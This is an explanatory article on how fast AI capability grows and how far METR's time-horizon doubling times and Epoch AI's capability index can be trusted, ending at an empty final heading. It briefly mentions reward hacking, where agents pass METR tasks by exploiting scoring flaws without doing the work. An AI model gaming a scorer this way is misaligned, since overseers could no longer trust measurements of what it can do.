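# How far can measured rates of AI progress be trusted?

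## What is a progress-rate metric, and why are ordinary test scores not enough?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run an AI system on the tasks and publish its score, usually the percentage it gets right, so that anyone can compare it with other systems tested on the same tasks. Each score describes one system on one date.

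A progress-rate metric instead mainly measures how fast AI capability changes over time. The two best known come from the research organisations METR and Epoch AI. METR publishes a "time horizon", the length of task that a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and tracks how many months that length takes to double. Epoch AI combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose trend is measured in points per year. Both are attempts to measure progress over periods longer than a year or two, which a percentage score on a single test does poorly.

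### Why percentages run out

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tried candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people could solve. AI systems at the time solved almost none of the puzzles. As of 14 May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had scored 3.0%, and the paper treats anything under 5% as probable noise.

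Eighteen months later, little of the test was left to solve. In its December 2025 review of the year, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In November, thezvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted ARC Prize's verified score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores in the yearly open contest on the same test rose similarly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records a winning score of 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents a puzzle, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 91.25% a year later.

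Those percentages are an unreliable measure of the speed of progress because they can't go above 100%. A system at 90.4% has only 9.6 points left to gain, however much better its successors are. The score rose by about 5 points a month between May and December 2025, by about 7.5 between December and July, and by little more than 1 between July and November. AI appears to have sped up and then nearly stopped, but the drop after July may reflect the limit on the score rather than slower progress.

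Progress is just as hard to see at the bottom of the scale. Chollet and colleagues list scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and its easier predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. An entry from the 2020 contest scored 17.0% on the older test and 1.6% on the newer one. Five years later, o3 scored 53.0% and 3.0%. Anyone who saw only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would have concluded that there was almost no progress in those five years.

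A benchmark's ceiling is the point at which systems solve nearly all of its tasks, so their scores no longer distinguish them. To find out how common this problem is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected statistical error, then converted the result into an index from 0 to 1. The index is close to 1 when the gap is very small relative to the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

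That count is approximate. The index measures how close together the leading systems score, regardless of how high, so a benchmark on which they are all stuck at a middling score would count as saturated too. It also depends on how much weight the estimate of error gives to the size of a test. When Akhtar and colleagues changed that weight, the ranking of the benchmarks held up well, but only about one in five stayed in the same band of the index. It does seem clear that even new benchmarks can saturate. By this measure, about 43% of those less than two years old had already saturated. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

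Test-makers respond by writing a harder test, and scores start again near zero. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1% at its launch. The new test also scores systems on how many actions they need, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% under the standard test conditions, so ARC-AGI-3 was also well on its way to needing a harder replacement.

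The same thing happens across tests at a single date. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 gets 92% on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition. Both scores are correct, but neither helps much in measuring how much better the next model is, because the first test leaves almost no room for a higher score and GPT-4 can answer almost none of the questions on the second.

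### Level and rate

A level is a system's position on a scale at one date, and a rate is how fast the best systems move along that scale. One can be high while the other is low, but they are easy to confuse because a high level often results from a fast rate.

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate the difference between level and rate. In January, Alder's best system completes tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes, and Birch's completes tasks that take 15. By the next January, Alder is at 120 minutes and Birch is at 240. Alder's starting level was four times higher, but Birch had the higher rate because its figure doubled every three months, while Alder's doubled once in the year. If both grew steadily, Birch caught up after eight months. A customer choosing a product in the first January needed to know the levels, while someone planning for the following year needed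 to know the rates as well.

Measured ability can therefore be wrong when the measured rate of progress is right, and vice versa. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy gives the wrong weight but the right weight loss over a month. We can't assume that errors in AI benchmarks are this constant, but the possibility is why the two quantities are treated separately.

### Doubling time and the logarithmic chart

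Birch's figures at three-month intervals were 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes. Growth of this kind, in which equal periods multiply the quantity by an equal factor, is exponential, and the natural way to describe it is by its doubling time. If $H_0$ is the starting value and $d$ the doubling time in months, the value after $t$ months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

On an ordinary chart Birch's line bends upwards ever more steeply, and the early values lie squashed along the bottom. A logarithmic scale spaces the axis by multiplication instead: the distance from 15 to 30 is the same as the distance from 120 to 240. Birch's five points then fall on a straight line. The reason is visible once one takes logarithms of both sides,

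$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{d},$$

which is the equation of a straight line in $t$ with slope $1/d$. So a straight line on a logarithmic chart means exponential growth. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that curves upwards means that the doubling time itself is shrinking.

The Indian Express compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the familiar observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. A percentage score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%, so a system that scores 60% has already passed the point where its score could double. Task length has no such upper limit in principle, though somebody still has to find or write the longer tasks.

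### The logistic curve

There is a way to recover a steadier scale from percentages, and most progress-rate metrics rest on it. It starts from the idea that success depends on the difference between how able a system is and how hard the task is. When the task is far too hard, success is very unlikely, and a modest improvement in ability changes little. When ability and difficulty match, the odds are even and every improvement counts. Once the task is easy, further ability again makes little difference to the result. Plotted, this gives an S-shape, the logistic curve:

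$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success, $C$ is the system's capability, $D$ is the task's difficulty, and the slope $a$ sets how sharply $P$ rises as $C$ increases relative to $D$. Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, with the score in place of $P$.

With $a$ set to 1, a system whose capability is four units below a task's difficulty succeeds about 2% of the time. The success rate is 12% at two units below, 50% when capability equals difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 98% at four units above. These four steps in capability are equal, but they raise the score by 10, 38, 38, and 10 points.

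The formula also works backwards, from a score to a position on the capability scale. Again with $a$ set to 1 and the benchmark's difficulty set to zero, the four ARC-AGI-2 scores give the following positions.

| System and date | Score | Points gained per month | Position on the logistic scale | Units gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, May 2025 | 3.0% | | −3.5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | 4.9 | −0.5 | 0.42 |
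| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 90.4% | 7.5 | 2.2 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% | 1.4 | 3.1 | 0.22 |

The fastest stretch is more than five times as fast as the slowest when measured in percentage points, but less than twice as fast on the logistic scale. Most of the apparent slowdown after July therefore came from measuring progress in percentage points.

The remaining slowdown is weak evidence of anything. Near either end of the curve, a change of one or two percentage points in the score greatly changes the result. If Astra had scored 97.9%, its position would be 3.8 and its monthly gain would be close to those of the earlier periods. The 3.0% at the start is within the range that Chollet and colleagues call noise. The Decoder also notes that Opus 5 only matched earlier top scores, so the best systems had reached that level somewhat before July. The logistic curve stretches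 the ends of the scale back out, but it cannot recover differences that the test had no suitable questions to measure. Using the curve also doesn't show that its shape is the right one.

### Three ways for a measurement to be valid

Even when the data form a straight line, the vertical axis may not measure what people care about. Three terms from testing theory help distinguish the possible failures.

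Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. ARC-AGI-1 was meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues later found that the entries in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by variations on brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits. For nearly half of the test, then, a right answer was poor evidence of reasoning.

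External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it was at best statistically tied with two existing models, and The Decoder reports that it improved far less over its predecessor there. The gain shrank even though both tests use puzzle games. We can't tell from two tests whether ARC-AGI-3 overstated the improvement or Witness was too insensitive to detect it, but a reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 score would have had no reason to question how well the gain carried over to other tests.

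Predictive validity is how well a metric forecasts later observations. METR first found that its time horizon doubled about every seven months, and The Indian Express reports that the doubling time fell to three or four months with more recent models. A forecaster using the seven-month figure would have expected the horizon to grow slightly more than threefold in a year, but at a doubling time of three and a half months it grows almost elevenfold.

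These can come apart. A test may be a dubious measure of reasoning and still forecast next year's scores on itself very well.

### Who relies on the rate

Forecasters need a rate of progress to extend a trend line. Sarma and colleagues list time-horizon metrics among the indicators that governments might watch in close to real time, and they advise officials to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans. One of their examples is AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own. How much warning officials would get depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of two working weeks is a tenfold increase, which takes about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 12 months if it doubles every three and a half.

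The Indian Express reports that Wall Street also follows METR's results closely while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope that the results will keep improving. AI companies can use the rate of progress to plan, because some of their safety rules take effect when a model crosses a set level of capability. The rate determines how long they have to prepare the safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which classes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

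All of these people want to know what AI can do in the world, but the numbers come from tests. METR's tasks cover programming and AI research, and critics quoted in The Indian Express doubt that the tasks represent even those fields properly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and so do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Ordinary jobs involve unclear instructions, mistakes that nobody can undo, and colleagues who change their minds, and benchmarks tend to leave these out. That is a good reason to distrust the level of ability they report, because a system that completes eight-hour test tasks may be far from able to do a day's work. It is harder to tell whether a benchmark that omits much of real work can still measure the rate of progress correctly.

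## How is METR's time horizon built?

METR calculates its rate of progress in two steps. It first converts each AI system's results on a set of tasks into a single length of time, the system's horizon. It then plots the horizons against the systems' release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Anything the tasks leave out can distort the measured rate only through those horizons.

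METR tests agents, which are AI models combined with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure on the reasoning that agents seem to have the skills for most single steps but often struggle to string many together. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a fair guide to how hard it is for an agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, found that it was, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

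### Choosing the tasks

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours, supplied 97. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which are single steps of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds.

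In one of the shortest tasks, the test-taker picks which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands), which takes a person about three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the test-taker writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the test-taker is given a program that tests trading strategies and has to make it run about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

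All of these tasks come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result. Each must also be a single, coherent piece of work. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

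Version 1.1 came out in January 2026 with 228 tasks. METR (2026) added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Some of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, counts 79 such families in version 1.1. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a standalone task.

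### Timing people

METR pays people to attempt the tasks and times them. Most are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the first version of the suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time. On the short SWAA tasks nearly every attempt succeeded, but on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 did. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of their product, where $n$ is the number of successful attempts. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the ordinary average is 110 minutes and the geometric mean is about 76. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric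 mean also suits a measure that works in doublings, because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back.

When a task has no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded at it, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It did this for 21 tasks in the first version. Nguyen and Fithian put the share in version 1.1 at 29%, or about 66 of the 228 tasks. Many of these are long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The part of the scale that matters most for the newest systems therefore depends largely on experts' estimates.

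The task times also depend on who is being timed. The people METR hires know the field but have never seen the project, which makes them slower. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real repairs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates on those repairs fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour task is therefore best read as two hours' work for a capable new hire, and someone who knows the project might need only a few minutes.

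### From runs to a horizon

METR next tries out each AI system on a small separate set of tasks, to choose suitable software for it and fix any spurious failures. It then makes six independent runs of the system on every task (about eight in the original paper), each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the system can process. The marking program scores each run, and people review any that look like reward hacking, in which the system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the task.

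METR scores every run as a success or a failure. When a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For HCAST tasks, this is the target the human test-takers were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. In Nguyen and Fithian's form, with simpler letters, it is

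$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b\,\log_2(t).$$

Here $t$ is a task's human time in minutes and $p$ is the probability that the system completes it. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The number $a$ is the system's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because $\log_2(1)$ is zero. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by $b$, so a larger $b$ means the system's chances fall faster as tasks get longer.

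The 50% horizon is the human time at which $p$ is one half. The left-hand side is then zero, so $a = b\,\log_2(t)$, and the horizon is

$$H = 2^{a/b}.$$

An invented system, Cedar, succeeds in 86% of its runs on 16-minute tasks and in 23% of its runs on 512-minute tasks (about eight and a half hours). Those rates correspond to log-odds of 1.8 and −1.2. The log-odds fall by 3 over the five doublings from 16 minutes to 512, so $b$ is 0.6. Sixteen minutes is four doublings above one minute, so $a$ is 1.8 + 4 × 0.6, or 4.2. Then $a/b$ is 7, and Cedar's horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. We can also use $a$ and $b$ to predict Cedar's success rate at any task length.

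| Human time of task | Log-odds, $4.2 - 0.6\log_2(t)$ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3.6 | 97% |
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes | −2.4 | 8% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes, which is Cedar's 80% horizon. With only two groups of tasks, the curve can pass exactly through both. Real results span many task lengths, so METR uses logistic regression, which finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

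The formula is the logistic curve of capability and difficulty in another form. Since $a - b\log_2(t)$ equals $b(\log_2(H) - \log_2(t))$, the logarithm of the horizon is the system's capability and the logarithm of human time is the task's difficulty. In item response theory, a family of statistical methods used in educational testing, researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how test-takers did on it. METR instead takes difficulty from the human timings, which lets it express capability in minutes and hours but also makes its results depend heavily on those timings.

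### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person. Many people take the figure to mean that an AI system can work on its own for two hours, a misreading that METR corrects in its frequently asked questions. The formula contains no term for the time the AI system spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. An agent could also spend a whole night failing at a task that takes a person ten minutes, and this would not raise its horizon.

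The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, and a system's chance of success can differ widely from one task to the next. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again may therefore not help much when someone needs one particular job done.

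A two-hour time horizon does not apply to all work that takes people two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields, and agents do worse on messier tasks even within software.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The second step requires only each system's horizon and release date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures from METR's chart, and four of them are enough to show the calculation.

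| System | Release | Horizon | $\log_2$ of horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

An increase of 1 in the last column is one doubling. Ordinary linear regression finds the straight line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. The line fitted to these four points rises by about 0.21 a month, so the doubling time is about 1/0.21, or 4.8 months. METR does the same with all the systems that were at the frontier when they came out.

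The release dates play no part in the first step, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. METR would fit GPT-5's curve the same way whether GPT-5 had come out in 2020 or 2025, and nothing in the procedure pushes later systems towards longer horizons. So the steady growth on the chart comes from the data. The choice of an exponential curve also rests on the data, at least for the early years. For systems released up to March 2025, METR also tried a straight line on an ordinary chart and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

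Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in any one system's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so if the suite happens to include easy ones, every system's horizon comes out too long. If that error multiplies all the horizons by the same factor, it moves the whole line up the logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

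Errors in the human times can cancel in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied those times in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though the horizons changed much more. The errors don't cancel if they grow or shrink with task length, because newer systems' horizons depend on longer tasks than older systems' do.

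### Placing the systems of 2019 and 2020

METR wrote the SWAA tasks, which take people a few seconds, because GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) would have failed almost every task that takes a person a minute or more. GPT-2 succeeds on these short tasks often enough for METR to fit a curve. Its horizon is 2 seconds, slightly less time than a person needs to pick out the shell script from four file names.

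OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 when Kwa and colleagues ran their tests, so they tested davinci-002, which OpenAI advertises as performing equally well. They plotted its result at GPT-3's release date.

These figures are rough, and GPT-2's is at the far left of the chart, where an error can change the slope of the fitted line most. But even a twofold error adds or removes only one doubling. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 and o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper, in April 2025. Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in those 74 months takes 11.7 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. If GPT-2's real horizon had been 4 seconds, there would have been 10.7 doublings, or one every 6.9 months. The regression also uses all the frontier systems in between, which reduces the effect further.

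A tenfold error would matter more. If GPT-2's horizon had really been 20 seconds, the same calculation would give a doubling time of nearly nine months. There is some reason to worry about how the short and long tasks were combined, because success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the rest of the suite instead of falling smoothly.

To check, Kwa and colleagues left out the SWAA tasks, fitted a trend to the systems of 2023 to 2025 and extended it backwards. Growth on the remaining, longer tasks was about 20% faster than the rate since 2019, which they judged close enough to agree. The early points seem reliable enough to estimate the long-run doubling time to within a month or so. They don't affect the rates METR calculates from 2023 or 2024 onwards, which are the ones that matter for the present.

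### The published rates

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). To get the interval, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs from their data. They found that o3 lay well above the trend line, a sign that progress might have sped up since 2024.

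Version 1.1 made the recent part of the trend steeper. METR compared the two versions over three periods. By then, the first version's results included systems up to November 2025.

| Systems in the fit | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because both lines start from the same three points. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and reused their old horizons. The other two rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. The two versions cover mostly the same AI systems, yet the doubling time fell by about a fifth. The horizons of two early GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while the horizon of the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from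 a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows roughly threefold in a year. It grows about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. All three periods in version 1.1 describe the same chart, so someone who quotes "METR's doubling time" without a starting year could mean any of them.

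By the spring of 2026, the suite was running short of tasks hard enough to measure the best systems. Most of the tasks behind the original measure took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). To estimate the point where a system's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

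METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite, and some open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. METR has typically collected about four attempts per task. At that rate, timing 16 tasks of one 40-hour week each would take 2,560 hours, slightly more than all the timings for the first version of the suite.

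In the update, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Both figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes them to The Information, a technology news site. The doubling time was seven months in March 2025, so the new figure suggests that progress has become almost twice as fast.

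The comparison with version 1.1 is less clear. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than version 1.1's figure from 2023 but longer than its figure from 2024. The second comparison doesn't show that progress has slowed, because changing the tasks can change the measured rate. Adding or removing 88 tasks moved the rate by a fifth in January, and the November suite extends to much longer work.

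## How are many benchmarks combined into one capability scale?

METR's suite ran short of hard tasks, and METR must pay people to attempt each long task it adds. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids that cost by reusing existing results from benchmarks that range from nearly solved to almost entirely unsolved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote the paper, and Google DeepMind funded it.

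### A curve for each benchmark

Simply averaging a system's scores wouldn't work, because a system tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than one tested only on hard ones. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate how hard each benchmark is at the same time as they estimate how capable each system is. They use the logistic curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

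Here $C_m$ is the capability of AI system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. Since $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, this is the earlier formula with a separate slope for each benchmark.

Benchmarks need separate slopes because some have a wider range of question difficulty than others. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small improvement takes a system from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope.

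Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the public scale. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A system at 140 points should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and a system at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so the same rise indicates nearly three times as much progress when it occurs on WeirdML.

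The scores are the only data in the calculation. As with the time horizon, release dates play no part.

### Comparing systems that never took the same test

Suppose there are three invented systems, Hazel, Maple and Rowan, and two benchmarks, Easy and Hard. Only Maple has taken both.

| System | Score on Easy | Score on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 50% | not tested |
| Maple | 88% | 12% |
| Rowan | not tested | 73% |

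To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and set Easy's difficulty to 0. Hazel scores 50% on Easy, so its capability equals Easy's difficulty, 0. Maple scores 88% on Easy, which puts it 2 units above Easy, so its capability is 2. Maple's 12% on Hard puts it 2 units below Hard, so Hard's difficulty is 4. Rowan scores 73% on Hard, which puts it 1 unit above Hard, so its capability is 5. Rowan is therefore 5 units ahead of Hazel, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 99% for Rowan on Easy and about 2% for Hazel on Hard.

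The whole comparison depends on Maple. If Maple had scored 5% on Hard instead of 12%, Hard's difficulty would be 4.9 and Rowan's capability 5.9. An error like this shifts the estimated capability of every system scored only on the harder benchmark. Those are mostly the newer systems, so the error also changes the measured rate of progress.

Real benchmarks also have unknown slopes, and the four scores in the table would not be enough to estimate them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out systems with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The current public version uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each quantity. Epoch AI now includes a system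 only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark is most informative.

The links between benchmarks vary in quality. In Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks, Llama 2-7B, a small model from July 2023, scores 17% on the primary-school problems of GSM8K. GPT-5 scores 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Neither has a score on the other's benchmark. The third benchmark, a mock school competition, helps to connect them, because GPT-5 scores 87% on it and five other systems have scores on both it and GSM8K. But all five score at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock competition. Scores change little with capability near the top and bottom of a benchmark's range, so this link is weak, and the index depends on its other benchmarks to connect the early systems with the recent ones.

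### Choosing a zero and a unit

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Because the data cannot determine where zero is or how big a unit is, whoever builds the scale has to choose both.

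Ho and colleagues fixed WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes two systems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning setting) at 150. The Celsius scale is similarly set by two points, with water freezing at 0 and boiling at 100. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 (high setting) is at 2.65, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 23 public points.

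Epoch AI warns that neither a score nor a slope on its index means anything on its own. The scale depends on the scores Epoch AI chose for two systems, one of which is GPT-5. If it had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150 and left the other score unchanged, every rate in points per year would be twice as high. The ratio between two rates doesn't depend on these choices, so if the index rises by 10 points in one year and 15 in the next, the second rise is one and a half times the first on any version of the scale. This doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability.

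### The measured rate, and how well it holds up

Among systems that set a new record when released, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the public scale. The rate is an average for 2023 to late 2025, a period in which Epoch AI finds that progress sped up. When Ho and colleagues added the few scores they had from earlier years, the rate fell to 0.42.

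Ho and colleagues checked whether the result depended on a handful of benchmarks by recalculating the rate 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on any single benchmark. But every smaller set came from the same collection, which they think leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the check can't show what rate a different kind of collection would give.

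The formula also reproduces the real scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. A simpler formula, in which the score rises in a straight line between 0% and 100%, fitted the whole dataset just as well. The logistic curve is therefore a reasonable choice, but not the only one that fits the data.

Developers might also train their systems to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results with those on which none had. Capability was estimated to be 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, or two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps at least that large 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the benchmark used to fix the scale, so the difference could be due to chance.

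### Converting the index into a time horizon

A capability of 2.65 is hard to picture, so Ho and colleagues looked for a way to convert it into METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the systems METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The result, with $H$ in minutes, is

$$H = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}.$$

GPT-4, with a capability score of 1.60, has an estimated time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 has one of about 3 hours. Both estimates are close to METR's own figures.

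The horizon doubles each time capability rises by $\ln 2 / 3.69$, or about 0.19 units. At 0.55 units a year, it doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues give four months in a footnote and about five in the main text. METR's doubling times from 2023 onwards were 5.4 and 4.3 months in the two versions of its suite.

This agreement is weaker support for either metric than it appears. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons, so it was likely to give a doubling time close to METR's. The index does account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. But Epoch AI points out that systems released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two measures covering the same years. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two metrics measure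 the same ability.

### What the method assumes

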